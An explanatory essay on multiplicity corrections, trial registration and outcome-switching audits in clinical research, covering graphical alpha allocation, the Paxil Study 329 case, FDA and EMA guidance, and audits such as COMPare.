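In 2009 Bretz and colleagues published a method that covers Holm, fixed sequences and many kinds of gate. The company draws a circle for each endpoint and writes a share of α in it, with the shares adding up to 5%. It then draws arrows between the circles and writes a fraction on each arrow. If an endpoint succeeds, each arrow leaving its circle moves that fraction of its share to another endpoint. The fractions on the arrows leaving a circle add up to 1.

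For the heart failure trial, the company might give 0.025 to admissions, 0.025 to deaths and nothing to exercise. One arrow sends the whole admissions share to deaths. Two arrows leave deaths, sending half of its share to admissions and half to exercise. The analysis then goes as follows:

1. Admissions passes, because 0.012 is below 0.025. The statistician removes its circle and adds its 0.025 to deaths, which now has 0.05.
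2. The arrow from deaths to admissions no longer leads anywhere, so the statistician recalculates the arrows. When circle *i* disappears, the new number on the arrow from *j* to *k* is (g_jk + g_ji × g_ik) / (1 − g_ji × g_ij), where g_jk is the old number on the arrow from *j* to *k*. For the arrow from deaths to exercise, this gives (½ + ½ × 0) / (1 − ½ × 1), which is 1.
3. Deaths passes, because 0.030 is below 0.05, and its whole share goes to exercise.
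4. Exercise fails, because 0.060 is above 0.05.

The company can make two claims. If the statistician had tested deaths first, that test would have failed at 0.025, and she would have come back to it after admissions succeeded. The FDA notes that the order in which she looks at the circles doesn't affect the result.

| Method, fixed before the trial | Admissions (0.012) | Deaths (0.030) | Exercise (0.060) | Claims |
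|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | Passes at 0.0167 | Fails at 0.0167 | Fails at 0.0167 | 1 |
| Holm | Passes at 0.0167 | Fails at 0.025 | Not tested | 1 |
| Sequence: exercise, admissions, deaths | Not tested | Not tested | Fails at 0.05 | 0 |
| Sequence: admissions, deaths, exercise | Passes at 0.05 | Passes at 0.05 | Fails at 0.05 | 2 |
| Graph | Passes at 0.025 | Passes at 0.05 | Fails at 0.05 | 2 |

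The same data support zero, one or two claims depending on the row, and each row keeps the risk of a false claim within 5%. The risk can exceed 5% if the company picks the row after seeing the p-values.

The graph protects the company against putting the endpoints in the wrong order, because either endpoint can succeed even if the other doesn't. But if the p-values had been 0.030 for admissions and 0.060 for deaths, a sequence starting with admissions would have allowed one claim and the graph none. A company should use a sequence if it is confident about its best endpoint and divide its allowance otherwise.

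When the European agency invited drug-industry statisticians to a workshop on the subject, their European federation said that graphs make trial planning more transparent and rigorous (EFSPI, 2012). It also warned that better statistical methods would not solve the whole problem, because approval also depends on biological plausibility and clinical relevance.

### All must succeed, or any may

When a trial has more than one primary endpoint, the most important question is how many have to succeed. Co-primary endpoints must all succeed. In the FDA's migraine example, a company may have to show both that more patients are free of pain two hours after a dose and that more are free of their most bothersome other symptom, such as nausea. With multiple primary endpoints, any one success is enough. The FDA's example is a burn treatment that might speed up healing or reduce scarring, either of which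 would be worthwhile.

Co-primary endpoints need no correction, because a trial must succeed on all of them and the company can't pick the better result. This requirement reduces power. If a trial has an 80% chance of success on each of two independent endpoints, its chance of succeeding on both is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. The FDA suggests aiming for about 90% on each, which raises the chance of succeeding on both to 81% but requires about a third more patients. The loss of power is smaller when the endpoints are correlated.

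Some people have proposed testing each co-primary endpoint at 6% or 7% to make up for the loss of power. The FDA refuses because this would weaken the evidence on aspects of the disease that the agency considers essential. It could also raise the trial's false positive rate. If a migraine drug works very well on pain but does nothing for nausea, it will almost certainly pass the test for pain, so that rate is essentially the 6% or 7% allowed for nausea.

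Splitting the error rate among several primary endpoints lowers the power of each test but gives the trial more chances to succeed. Suppose the same trial uses Bonferroni to test two endpoints at 0.025 each. Its power on each falls from 80% to about 71%. If the drug affects both endpoints and their results are independent, the trial has about a 92% chance of at least one success. If the drug affects only one, the chance of detecting that effect is about 71%, and getting back to 80% takes about a fifth more patients.

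The heart failure trial would count as a failure if all three endpoints were co-primary, because it missed the exercise endpoint, but as a success if only admissions and deaths were co-primary.

A third option is to combine several events into one composite endpoint, such as the time until a patient first has a heart attack or stroke, or dies. The company then runs a single test and needs no correction. A composite that includes death can also fix a flaw in the example. A patient who dies at home can't later go into hospital, so a drug that killed people quickly could reduce admissions. The EMEA recommends including death in an endpoint of this kind.

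A different problem with composites is that the least serious events may account for most of the result. RENAAL, a trial of losartan in patients with diabetes, combined doubling of serum creatinine (a blood measure of kidney function), kidney failure and death. Creatinine doubling made up 52% of the first events and death 29%. The EMEA objects to companies advertising a composite as if the drug had improved each part. If a trial measures "death or liver transplantation" and few patients die, the company can't claim that the drug reduces mortality.

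### What the regulators ask for

The ten-page European document remained in use for years after the EMA released a draft of a new guideline in 2017 (Taylor, 2017, *European Regulatory Roundup*). The EMA's *Draft consolidated 3-year rolling work plan for the Methodology Working Party* (2025) still listed the revision as ongoing in December 2025, and the agency planned a workshop on the subject for 2026.

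The FDA was also slow to publish its guidance, which was partly meant to meet a commitment under a 2007 law. The draft came out in January 2017 and the final version in October 2022. According to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Guidance Aims To Tackle Challenges In Multi-Endpoint Trials* (2022), the final version was about half as long as the draft. The economists Niehaus, Viviano and Wüthrich welcomed the guidance in *Comment on “Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials”* (2022) as an attempt to clarify a practice that had become "quite confused (and confusing!)".

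The two regulators agree on most points:

- The company must specify its primary endpoints, any secondary endpoints on which it wants to base a claim, and its method for dividing α before it sees the results.
- The 5% limit covers the primary and secondary endpoints together, but not the exploratory ones.
- A secondary endpoint can support a claim only if the trial has succeeded on its primary objective.

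Both regulators allow more than one method. The FDA tells companies to choose the most powerful one that suits the trial and keeps the error rate within the limit. The EMEA puts more weight on whether doctors can interpret the result. It also tells companies with several unplanned tests to use Bonferroni or an equally conservative method and accept the loss of power.

When the main test fails, companies sometimes look for a success elsewhere, and the EMEA restricts the usual ways of doing this. It says it is highly unlikely to accept a claim about a subgroup of patients if the drug had no significant effect on the whole trial population. It also rules out making up for a disappointing average by counting "responders", the patients who improved by more than some chosen amount.

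### Safety data

Testing for harm reverses the usual priorities, because missing a real harm is much worse than raising a false alarm. A false positive on effectiveness can put a useless drug on the market, whereas a false positive on safety usually leads to a closer look at the data.

Suppose a trial gives a drug to 300 patients and a placebo to another 300, and records 40 kinds of side effect. Liver injury occurs in 18 patients on the drug and 6 on placebo, for a p-value of about 0.01. With a Bonferroni correction the threshold would be 0.05/40, or 0.00125, and the company could report no significant difference in liver injury. Recording more side effects would lower the threshold further and make a real harm easier to miss. Without a correction, a harmless drug would produce about two false alarms in 40 independent tests, one of which would suggest harm. Investigating it would be a small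 burden compared with missing a real harm.

The EMEA calls correcting for multiple tests "counterproductive" when a company runs many tests to flag possible risks. It gives p-values little weight for side effects in general, because a large difference in a serious side effect is a concern whatever the p-value. Whether to correct is also a question when testing if an AI model is dangerous. OpenAI's biology study, for example, used a corrected test.

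The exemption doesn't cover safety benefits that a company wants to claim. If it plans to advertise that its drug causes less bleeding than a rival drug, bleeding belongs in the family of endpoints that share the 5% error rate. The FDA takes the same position on safety outcomes that a company tests formally, and its guidance doesn't cover other safety analyses.

The EMEA treats deaths differently depending on the direction of the result. If a trial misses its primary endpoint but unexpectedly shows fewer deaths on the drug, as the carvedilol trials did, the agency wants further studies. If the trial shows more deaths, the agency may refuse a licence even if deaths were not in the testing plan. This is inconsistent if p-values are supposed to measure evidence the same way in both directions, but it makes sense for an agency that has to weigh the harm each mistake could do.

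### Do corrections punish curiosity?

Many researchers find these corrections unfair. Two companies could run identical trials of the same drug and each get a p-value of 0.030 for deaths. The first company, which measured nothing else, can claim that the drug saves lives. The second also measured admissions and exercise and used a Bonferroni correction, so it can't make that claim, even though its evidence about deaths is just as good and it has learned more about the drug.

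The second company lost its claim about deaths because it divided its allowance equally among three endpoints, which let it claim whichever one succeeded. Under the EMEA's principle, several analyses raise the false positive rate only if the company can choose the most favourable one. The second company could have measured all three endpoints and still tested deaths at the full 5%, either by naming deaths as the first in a sequence or by calling the other two exploratory. It would then have kept its claim about deaths and still published everything it found.

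This is a good but incomplete answer, because planning for more claims still has drawbacks. The FDA advises companies to limit their secondary endpoints, because each additional one either reduces the others' chances of success or is placed in a testing order that may stop before reaching it. The answer also doesn't explain why the 5% allowance should apply to each trial separately. A company that tested admissions, deaths and exercise in three separate trials would have 5% for each and would need no correction, although its chance of at least one false claim would be about 14% if the drug affected none of them. In *Navigating priorities from regulatory perspective* (Roes, 2025), the chair of the EMA's methodology group described error control as a feature of the individual trial "for now". Setting the allowance per trial is a convention, useful mainly because regulators can see where a trial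 begins and ends.

Roes, who was giving his personal views, was more worried that the methods above only determine which claims a company can make, when patients and doctors need to know how large a benefit is. The usual confidence interval, which gives a range of plausible sizes for an effect, takes no account of the other endpoints. The EMEA had pointed out in 2002 that for many complex methods nobody had worked out intervals that agree with the tests. A company may therefore have a valid claim that its drug reduces deaths but no equally valid range for the size of the reduction. Roes said that trial designers largely neglect this problem.

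## 2000 to 2007: trial registration becomes mandatory

Regulators can hold a company to its plan because they have the protocol and the SAP, but doctors who read about the trial in a journal often have neither. Registration gives them a short public version of the plan. The idea is older than the guidelines described so far. *Publication bias* (Simes, 1986) showed that conclusions about treatments for ovarian cancer depended on whether reviewers included unpublished trials, and it proposed an international registry of all clinical trials.

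Researchers enter a trial in a registry before they know how it will turn out, so a reviewer who starts from the registry has a list that doesn't depend on the results and can ask about each missing trial by name. Journal articles cover only the trials that authors wrote up and editors accepted, and a reviewer who relies on them can't count the rest. The FDA's files gave De Vries and colleagues a list of antidepressant trials that didn't depend on the results.

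The United States was the first country to make registration a legal duty. A 1997 act of Congress required the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to set up a registry of drug trials for serious and life-threatening conditions (Sheehan, 2008, *Clinical Trials Registration and Results Reporting*). Sponsors had to enter a trial within 21 days of protocol approval. The registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened on 29 February 2000.

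According to *Deficiencies in the transfer and availability of clinical trials evidence*, the early registry concentrated on helping trials recruit patients and on holding investigators accountable, rather than on catching selective reporting. Patients looking for a trial need to know where it is and who can join, but have little use for an exact definition of the primary outcome. That definition was more useful to researchers who write systematic reviews, and *Clinical Trial Registration* credits a group made up mainly of these researchers with creating a separate register, ISRCTN, between 1998 and 2000.

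### Study 329

Between 1994 and 1997 SmithKline Beecham, the maker of carvedilol, also tested its antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) on adolescents in a trial known as Study 329. Twelve centres in the United States and Canada randomly assigned 275 patients aged 12 to 18 to eight weeks of paroxetine, the older antidepressant imipramine, or a placebo. The 2001 article reporting the trial described paroxetine as "generally well tolerated and effective" for major depression in adolescents.

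The protocol had named two primary and six secondary outcomes. Both primary outcomes used the Hamilton depression scale, a clinician's rating from 0 to 52. They were the change in total score by the end of the eight weeks and the proportion of "responders", whose score had at least halved or had fallen to 8 or below. Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015), in *Restoring Study 329*, obtained the patient data and ran the analysis in the protocol. Average scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine, 9.0 on imipramine and 9.1 on placebo (p = 0.20), and neither drug beat the placebo on any planned outcome. Patients on paroxetine had more suicidal thoughts and behaviour.

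The only significant results in the article came from four outcomes that did not appear in any version of the protocol. The company's internal report on the trial had compared each drug with placebo on 28 variables, in two versions of the data, which makes 56 comparisons for paroxetine alone. If the drug did nothing, 56 tests at the 5% level would produce, on average, between one and two significant results in its favour. Four is more than that, but chance errors in measures of mood from the same patients tend to be correlated, so the excess is weak evidence that the drug worked.

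The protocol also allowed the analysts to compare pairs of groups only if an overall test of all three groups reached significance, a rule of the kind that regulators now recommend. The company's report and the article gave the pairwise results but left out the overall test, which was not significant when Le Noury and colleagues ran it.

The company, by then GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), replied that the article "accurately reflects the honestly-held views of the clinical investigator authors". The article's defenders are right that it reported that the two primary outcomes did not reach statistical significance, with p-values of about 0.11 and 0.13, which is why the journal's editors long refused to retract it. But readers could not have known that the four successful outcomes were added late. *Clinical Trials and Drug Promotion*, which used company documents that emerged in litigation, describes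 this kind of selective reporting as invisible without such documents.

GSK said the four outcomes belonged to an "analysis plan" that it had written about two months before it broke the blind. If so, the change came late but before anyone could know which outcomes would favour paroxetine, and E9 would have allowed some changes at that stage. Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GSK for the plan but never received it. They had competing interests, since one of them had testified against GSK in lawsuits over paroxetine and a law firm had paid another for expert analysis of documents from a class action over the trial. But they followed the company's protocol, sent GSK their own analysis plan for approval, and published the data. A dated public record of the outcomes would have let readers check whether GSK chose them before it broke the blind.

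In June 2004 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued GSK for "repeated and persistent fraud", accusing it of concealing problems with paroxetine's safety and effectiveness in young people. The company settled for $2.5 million and promised to make its trial data accessible. In 2012 GSK agreed to pay the US government $3 billion to settle charges that included promoting paroxetine for adolescents, for whom the FDA had never approved it.

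The article is still in print, but the journal attached an expression of concern to it in 2025, after a lawyer sued the publisher and the journal's owner to force a retraction. Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026) reports that a judge dismissed the suit in March 2026 because the lawyer had not shown that a journal article counts as a consumer good. The journal's review was still open.

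### The editors' rule

In September 2004, three months after Spitzer sued, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), a group of editors of leading medical journals, announced that its members' journals would not publish results from an ongoing trial unless the researchers had registered it by September 2005. The registry had to belong to a non-profit organisation and be free for anyone to search. According to *The ICMJE and URM*, only ClinicalTrials.gov met these conditions at the time.

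The rule gave companies a commercial reason to register trials, because a favourable article in a respected journal helps to sell a drug. Bhatt (2008), in *Registration of clinical trials*, recalls that companies and researchers had resisted registration, fearing it would be a burden and stifle competition, but he calls the response since then overwhelming. *Update on the clinical trial landscape* dates the first rise in registrations to 2005. By May 2022 ClinicalTrials.gov listed more than 400,000 studies, including observational ones.

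The editors' rule works best against outcome switching, where somebody wants to publish an article. It does less about failed trials that go unpublished, because a company that doesn't want to publish loses nothing when a journal refuses. If the sponsor registered such a trial in the hope of a better result, the registration at least leaves a public record of it.

### What a registry entry contains

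In 2006 the World Health Organization (WHO) set out 20 items that every entry should contain, including the primary outcome and the key secondary ones. An entry also gives the trial's design, its funding source and when the researchers will measure each outcome. How much an entry restricts the researchers depends on its wording. The precise entry below follows Study 329's protocol, and the vague one is invented.

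| Field | Vague entry | Precise entry |
|---|---|---|
| Primary outcome | Improvement in depression | Change in total score |
| Measure | Standard rating scales | Hamilton depression scale, 0 to 52 |
| Time frame | During treatment | From the start of treatment to the end of week 8 |

The researchers could have reported the Hamilton score, the proportion of responders or the answers to the depression questions from a separate diagnostic interview, in any week from the first to the eighth, and still matched the vague entry. The precise entry lets a reader identify the one result the article should report first and check whether it does.

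If researchers register a trial after it has finished, they can list whichever outcome did best, and the entry will match the article. Readers should therefore check whether the trial was registered before it began, as well as how the outcomes are worded.

If a registry keeps every earlier version of an entry, readers can also see when the outcomes changed. Suppose the antidepressant trial begins in January 2027 and takes its last measurement in March 2028. If the researchers replace the questionnaire score with sleep quality in February 2027, when few patients have finished, they have probably reconsidered the design. The same edit in June 2028 would suggest that they had seen the results. These dates are only a rough guide, because E9's deadline is the unblinding, which may come months after the last visit. In Study 329, the last visit was in May 1997 and the company broke the blind in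 October, so an edit made that August might have been legitimate even though it would look suspicious in a registry.

Even a precise entry leaves most of the analysis open. A good SAP settles seven choices for a single outcome, but the entry above fixes only the definition and the time point. If each of the other five choices has two defensible options, there are still 32 ways to analyse the registered outcome. Such choices are ordinary. For example, the Study 329 protocol filled in missing scores by carrying each patient's last one forward, which was standard in the 1990s. By 2015 better methods existed, and the journal's reviewers asked Le Noury and colleagues to add one for comparison.

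### The duty to register and the duty to report

The 1997 act and the editors dealt with registration, which makes public that a trial exists and what it will measure, but not with the reporting of results. Maine went further in 2005 with a law that required companies selling prescription drugs there to register their trials and post the results on a public website. The state repealed the law in 2011.

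Congress made reporting a national requirement in the FDA Amendments Act of 2007, which took effect that September. ClinicalTrials.gov opened its results database a year later. According to *FDAAA 801 and the Final Rule*, the government issued the detailed regulation in September 2016, and sponsors had to comply from 18 April 2017, almost ten years after the act.

| | Registering | Reporting |
|---|---|---|
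| Deadline | Before the first participant enrols, under the editors' rule | One year after the primary completion date, under US law |
| What becomes public | Design, planned outcomes, time frames | Results for the primary and secondary outcomes, statistical tests, side effects |
| What happens otherwise | Journals may refuse the article; the FDA can seek fines | The FDA can seek fines; the NIH can withhold grants |
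| What it helps readers detect | Missing trials and switched outcomes | Unfavourable results that no journal published |

The primary completion date is the day on which researchers take the last measurement for the primary outcome. The American reporting duty covers trials of products that the FDA regulates, except the earliest drug trials (Phase 1) and small feasibility studies of medical devices. National Law Review's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026) notes that the duty applies whether or not the product reaches the market. This closes a gap in the editors' policy, because a company that abandons a failed drug has no reason to write an article about it.

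Reporting also makes outcome switching harder to hide. If a company posts the results of its registered primary outcome but publishes an article about a different one, readers can see both the switch and the omitted result. Reporting does not improve a badly planned trial, however, and Gottfried (2026) notes in *FDA Sends Notices To More Than 2,200 Sponsors* that the law sets no requirements for how sponsors design or conduct their trials.

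### Who complies, and what happens to those who don't

Not everyone followed the editors' rule at first. Auditors examined 323 randomised trials in heart disease, rheumatology and gastroenterology that 40 often-cited journals published in 2008. NEJM Clinician reports that 28% were unregistered and that researchers had registered another 14% only after the trial ended. Fewer than half had an adequate registry entry. Some of these trials may have begun before the rule, which would make compliance look worse than it was among new trials, but the journals still published them.

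FDA (2026) found in an internal analysis that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law's reporting requirement had no results on ClinicalTrials.gov. That probably understates the problem, since it leaves out trials whose sponsors posted results late. On 30 March 2026 the agency sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers responsible for more than 3,000 trials. Some of those trials had publicly funded sponsors, so commercial secrecy can't fully explain the missing results.

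The reminders were voluntary. Formal enforcement starts with a private warning, called a "pre-notice", which gives the sponsor 30 days to fix the problem. If the FDA then confirms a violation, it issues a public notice of noncompliance and allows another 30 days. After that, it can seek penalties of up to $10,000 for each day the violation continues.

In July 2026, FDA's *Notices of Noncompliance and Civil Money Penalty Actions* listed eight notices since 2021 and no fines. The agency had recorded a response letter for six of the eight, dated three to ten months after the notice. In October it sent letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

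When the FDA had issued only five notices, the campaign group UAEM found that they had been highly successful in getting sponsors to comply. If that is right, the FDA may not need to issue many fines, but it does need to send far more than two notices a year. The evidence is thin, because the FDA chose those few cases, and a company may respond to a public notice that names it but ignore one of 2,200 reminders.

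Sponsors do report when the FDA is waiting for a particular study. The agency often approves a drug on condition that the company carries out further trials, or accepts the company's promise to do so. *Study*, a July 2026 news report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, describes research that found companies had completed these studies for nearly nine in ten drugs and that the great majority of the results were public.

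## 2004 to 2026: audits compare what was registered with what was published

In about a third of the medical studies that researchers have audited, the primary outcome in the journal article differs from the one in the registry or protocol. Exposing outcome switching in Study 329 required documents from a lawsuit, but anyone can check an ordinary registered trial for it in a few hours.

### How an audit works

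The auditor first finds a version of the plan that the results can't have influenced, ideally the last one dated before the first patient enrolled. She lists every primary and secondary outcome in it and when each was to be measured, then searches the article and its appendices for each one. Suppose the registry entry for the imaginary antidepressant trial lists four outcomes, all measured at week 8, and the article also reports four.

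| Outcome at week 8 | Registry entry | Article | Auditor's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire score | Primary | Secondary | Demoted |
| Sleep quality | Secondary | Primary | Promoted |
| Anxiety | Secondary | Absent | Missing |
| Days off work | Secondary | Secondary | Correct |
| Quality of life | Absent | Secondary | Added |

Someone who read only the article would see one primary outcome and three secondary ones, and would have no reason to suspect anything.

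CONSORT, the main guideline on how to report randomised trials, requires authors to report every outcome they planned, but allows them to change outcomes after the trial has begun if they describe the changes and give their reasons.

Auditors have to exclude many trials because the plan was registered too late or is too vague. *Is Mandatory Prospective Trial Registration Working to Prevent Publication of Unregistered Trials* audited five psychiatry journals that required registration, starting with 181 trials that should have complied. Of these, 21 were never registered and 61 were registered after the trial had begun, half of those at least a year late. After the auditors also excluded trials with unclear outcomes or inaccessible protocols, 60 remained.

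### The first audits

The first large audit used the files of ethics committees, which have to approve a trial before it begins. *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials* (Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2004) examined 102 trials that had been submitted to the committees for Copenhagen and Frederiksberg in Denmark in 1994 and 1995 and later published in journals. It compared each article with the latest protocol, so a change submitted to the committee as an amendment did not count as a discrepancy.

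Of the 82 trials with a stated primary outcome, 51 (62%) had a major discrepancy between the protocol and the published article. Researchers had demoted a primary outcome in 26 trials and omitted one in 20. In 12 they had promoted a non-primary outcome, and in 11 the article had a primary outcome that the protocol didn't mention. None of the articles acknowledged the change.

Chan and colleagues also asked the researchers whether they had left any outcomes unreported. Of the 49 who replied, 42 wrongly said no. Many had probably forgotten, since the protocols were years old and a typical trial had 27 outcomes. Auditors therefore can't rely on researchers' recollection.

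Two audits in 2009 used registries instead. Mathieu and colleagues (2009), in *Comparison of registered and published primary outcomes in randomized controlled trials*, examined the 323 heart, rheumatology and gastroenterology trials discussed earlier. Only 147 had an adequate registry entry, and in 46 of these (31%) the registered and published primary outcomes differed. Ewart, Lausen and Millian (2009), in *Undisclosed changes in outcomes in randomized controlled trials*, found an undisclosed change to a primary outcome in 34 of 110 trials (31%) and to a secondary outcome in 70%.

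The difference from the Danish trials does not show that registration halved the problem. Mathieu and colleagues excluded poorly registered trials, and the researchers behind the remaining trials were presumably more careful than most. A protocol also contains more detail than a registry entry, so an article can contradict it in more ways.

The largest pooled estimate comes from *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023), a review of 89 audits, nearly all of them in medicine. Seventy of the audits checked primary outcomes, covering 6,314 studies, and the review estimated that between 29% and 37% of studies have a primary outcome discrepancy. For secondary outcomes the range was 50% to 75%. These ranges are for the average across audits, and individual audits vary so much that a new one could be expected to find primary outcome discrepancies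 in anywhere from 10% to 68% of studies.

Some of that variation comes from the auditors. In 57 of the 89 audits, they did not report whether the articles had disclosed the changes, and in 35 they did not report which version of the registry entry they had used. The pooled figure of about a third therefore includes some openly explained changes, and it may miss others that researchers hid by editing the registry entry.

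### COMPare

Most audits come out years after the articles they criticise. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) tried to correct the articles while doctors were still reading them. Their team at Oxford checked every trial published between 19 October and 30 November 2015 in five leading medical journals, all of which CONSORT listed as endorsers. According to the project's website, the checking lasted until January 2016.

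The team looked for a protocol that predated each trial, but found a public one for only 29 of the 67. For the rest, they used the registry entry, going back to earlier versions where necessary. One researcher coded each trial, a second checked the coding, and a senior academic then repeated the work. This took one to seven hours per trial.

Goldacre and colleagues found that only nine of the 67 trials needed no correction. The trial researchers correctly reported 76% of their 97 planned primary outcomes and 55% of their 818 planned secondary outcomes. They also added 365 outcomes, about five per trial, without saying that these were new, although CONSORT asks researchers to declare such additions.

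They sent the journals a letter about each of the other 58 trials, listing the discrepancies without commenting on the authors' motives.

| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Undeclared new outcomes per trial | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 6.4 | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 8.3 | 2 | 2 (online) |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 4.1 | 11 | 0 |
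| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 8.0 | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) | 22 | 96% | 2.9 | 20 | 0 |

The journals published 23 of the 58 letters, or 40%. *The Lancet* gave readers only two weeks to submit letters but took 150 days on average to publish them. The *BMJ* formally corrected one article's outcomes, and no other journal corrected any. The *BMJ* percentage is based on only four primary outcomes, so it shows little about how that journal usually performs.

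### The journals' defences

The NEJM's deputy editor replied that the journal had never required authors to comply with CONSORT, that it lacked the space to report every outcome, and that any interested reader could compare the article with the protocol and the registry entry. Goldacre and colleagues answered that the journal had found space for many unplanned outcomes, and that readers assume somebody has already made the comparison. Both answers are fair, although the NEJM had the best record of the five journals. It reported 27 of 28 primary outcomes correctly, and 19 of its 22 trials had a publicly available protocol from before the trial. A reader could have checked most of the trials, but very few doctors will spend several hours doing so.

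*JAMA*'s editors said that inaccurate registry entries were more a matter for the people who run the registries. They also said they would not normally consider letters that only pointed out unpublished secondary outcomes.

The *Annals* editors wrote in an unsigned critique that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". They argued that trials can't be perfectly designed in advance, that registry entries are often vague or out of date, and that the protocol is the better source. Goldacre and colleagues replied that CONSORT allows changes as long as authors declare them, and that they had used protocols wherever they could find them. None of the five *Annals* trials had a publicly available protocol from before it began. The article on one trial said the protocol was available on request, but when the team asked for it, the drug's manufacturer, Gilead, told them it was confidential.

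The *Annals* editors were right about registries. EASE's *Comparison of primary outcomes in protocols* (2017) summarises an audit of cancer trials in which the outcomes on ClinicalTrials.gov were often poorly described and did not always reflect the protocol. But a mismatch between a public registry entry and a private protocol makes the problem worse, because researchers can then cite whichever plan the article follows. In April 2016 *Annals* began requiring authors to submit their protocols for publication. Lewis's *Journal to Publish Clinical Trial Protocols* linked the new rule to COMPare's findings, but *Annals* told reporters that it had already planned the change.

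The NEJM also disputed the audit's accuracy, giving journalists a list of six supposed errors in the coding of a hepatitis C trial. Goldacre and colleagues rejected all six, and showed that in one case the editors had confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after treatment ended. Goldacre's team acknowledges two errors among 756 discrepancies. There may be more errors, since only 20 of the 58 research teams replied, and the teams whose journals rejected the letters had little reason to.

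### What the authors said

The trial researchers' replies, which Goldacre and colleagues analysed in a companion paper, include a better defence than any the editors offered. Researchers on PATHWAY-2, which compared drugs for treatment-resistant high blood pressure, said they had published their SAP, and registered every outcome in the article, before unblinding. Drug regulators would recognise this argument, because E9 also sets its deadline at unblinding.

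COMPare counted outcomes as prespecified only if they were set before the trial began, and CONSORT likewise requires articles to declare changes made after that point. A trial can therefore fail the audit even when there was no risk that its researchers picked a favourable result. PATHWAY-2 still had a problem, because the auditors found three different sets of outcomes from around the same time, in two registries and a protocol. Readers could have judged the changes if the article had explained them.

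Another team objected to how COMPare counts outcomes. COMPare treats each time point as a separate outcome, so it counted 21 undeclared outcomes in one *BMJ* trial, largely because the article gave depression and anxiety scores at every visit up to 24 months. The rule makes sense when researchers measure something six times and report only the best result. Here they reported every visit, which hides nothing, although readers still couldn't tell which visit was meant to matter most.

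The finding that 58 of 67 trials misreported their outcomes therefore measures how often authors and journals broke a reporting rule. It is much weaker evidence of how many trials reached a wrong conclusion, which Goldacre and colleagues did not try to estimate.

Only eight teams publicly acknowledged a specific discrepancy. Three others thought their mistake was failing to update the registry to match the article. That update would have hidden the discrepancy from anyone who read only the latest registry entry.

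Editors could catch discrepancies more easily than outside auditors, since they can ask the authors before publication. But sending reviewers the registration details doesn't seem to be enough. The 2023 review mentions a trial that tried this and found no effect, and *Discrepancy review* has since tested having one dedicated reviewer check for discrepancies.

### Changes inside the registry

ClinicalTrials.gov and the German registry keep every earlier version of an entry, but until recently these were hard to download in bulk. For *A Comprehensive Assessment of Changes to Prespecified Trial Outcomes*, Holst, Haslberger and colleagues used new software to collect the full histories of 1,747 trials with published results, run at German university medical centres between 2009 and 2017. In 592 of them (34%), the researchers had changed a registered outcome after the trial started.

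That figure shows how much an auditor can miss by reading only the current entry. It isn't a rate of outcome switching, because it includes changes of any severity. In the 2023 review, auditors who used the latest version seemed to find fewer discrepancies than those who used the original, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

### Changes to the analysis, and whether they were blind

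To check the analysis as well as the outcomes, an auditor needs the protocol or the SAP. Coskinas, Simes and Martin (2022), in *Changes to design and analysis elements of research plans*, audited 181 trials from the Australian New Zealand registry and obtained protocols or similar documents for 124, in most cases only by requesting them. For each plan, they checked the primary outcome, the patients analysed, the eligibility criteria, the sample size, the main method of analysis and, in trials with several arms, which arms the researchers compared.

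They found clear or probable changes in 111 of the 124 trials (90%). An audit that compared only outcomes would have missed the most common kind of change, which was to the method of analysis. Among the 118 trials that had changed or might have, the method of analysis differed in 83 and the primary outcome in 52.

The documents rarely showed when the researchers had made these decisions. In six of the 111 trials, the researchers had clearly made them without knowing the results, and in four they had clearly known the results. For the other 101, the auditors couldn't tell.

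Coskinas and colleagues then wrote to the investigators. After the replies, they counted 78 trials with confirmed changes, and in 61 of these the researchers had made the changes while blinded. They conclude that most of the trials had not undergone illegitimate changes.

This is reassuring if the replies were accurate. But the auditors accepted them without question, and Chan and colleagues had found that most researchers who answered such questions were wrong about their own trials. Even if every reply was accurate, 17 trials (14% of the 124) had changes that nobody confirmed as blind, and another 35 remained unclear. The share with a possibly biased change is therefore between almost none and 42%, too wide a range to show whether such changes were common.

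Two patterns in the data suggest that outside scrutiny helps. In drug trials, where regulators read the SAP, the odds of a changed analysis were about a third of those in other trials. In trials with public protocols, the odds of any change were about a fifth of those in trials whose protocols the auditors had to request. Careful teams may be more willing to publish their protocols, so publication may not have caused this difference.

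Chan and colleagues accept that researchers may have to drop an outcome if they can't measure it in practice, or if new evidence shows that the measure is unreliable. Coskinas and colleagues recommend that protocols include contingency plans for foreseeable problems, such as slow recruitment, patients who stop treatment and missing data. If the protocol already states what the team will do when 20% of the scores are missing, the team doesn't have to change its plan when that happens.

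### How often switches favour significant results

If researchers changed outcomes for reasons unrelated to the results, the changes should favour statistical significance about as often as they work against it. An auditor counts a change as favouring significance if it adds a significant primary outcome or removes a non-significant one.

| Audit | Studies checked | Primary outcome changed | Changes the auditors could classify | Favoured significant results |
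|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | 82 | 51 (62%) | 30, plus 11 that went both ways | 16 |
| Mathieu and colleagues | 147 | 46 (31%) | 23 | 19 |
| *Outcome switching in cohort studies of interventions* | 124 | 60 (48%) | 57 | 44 |

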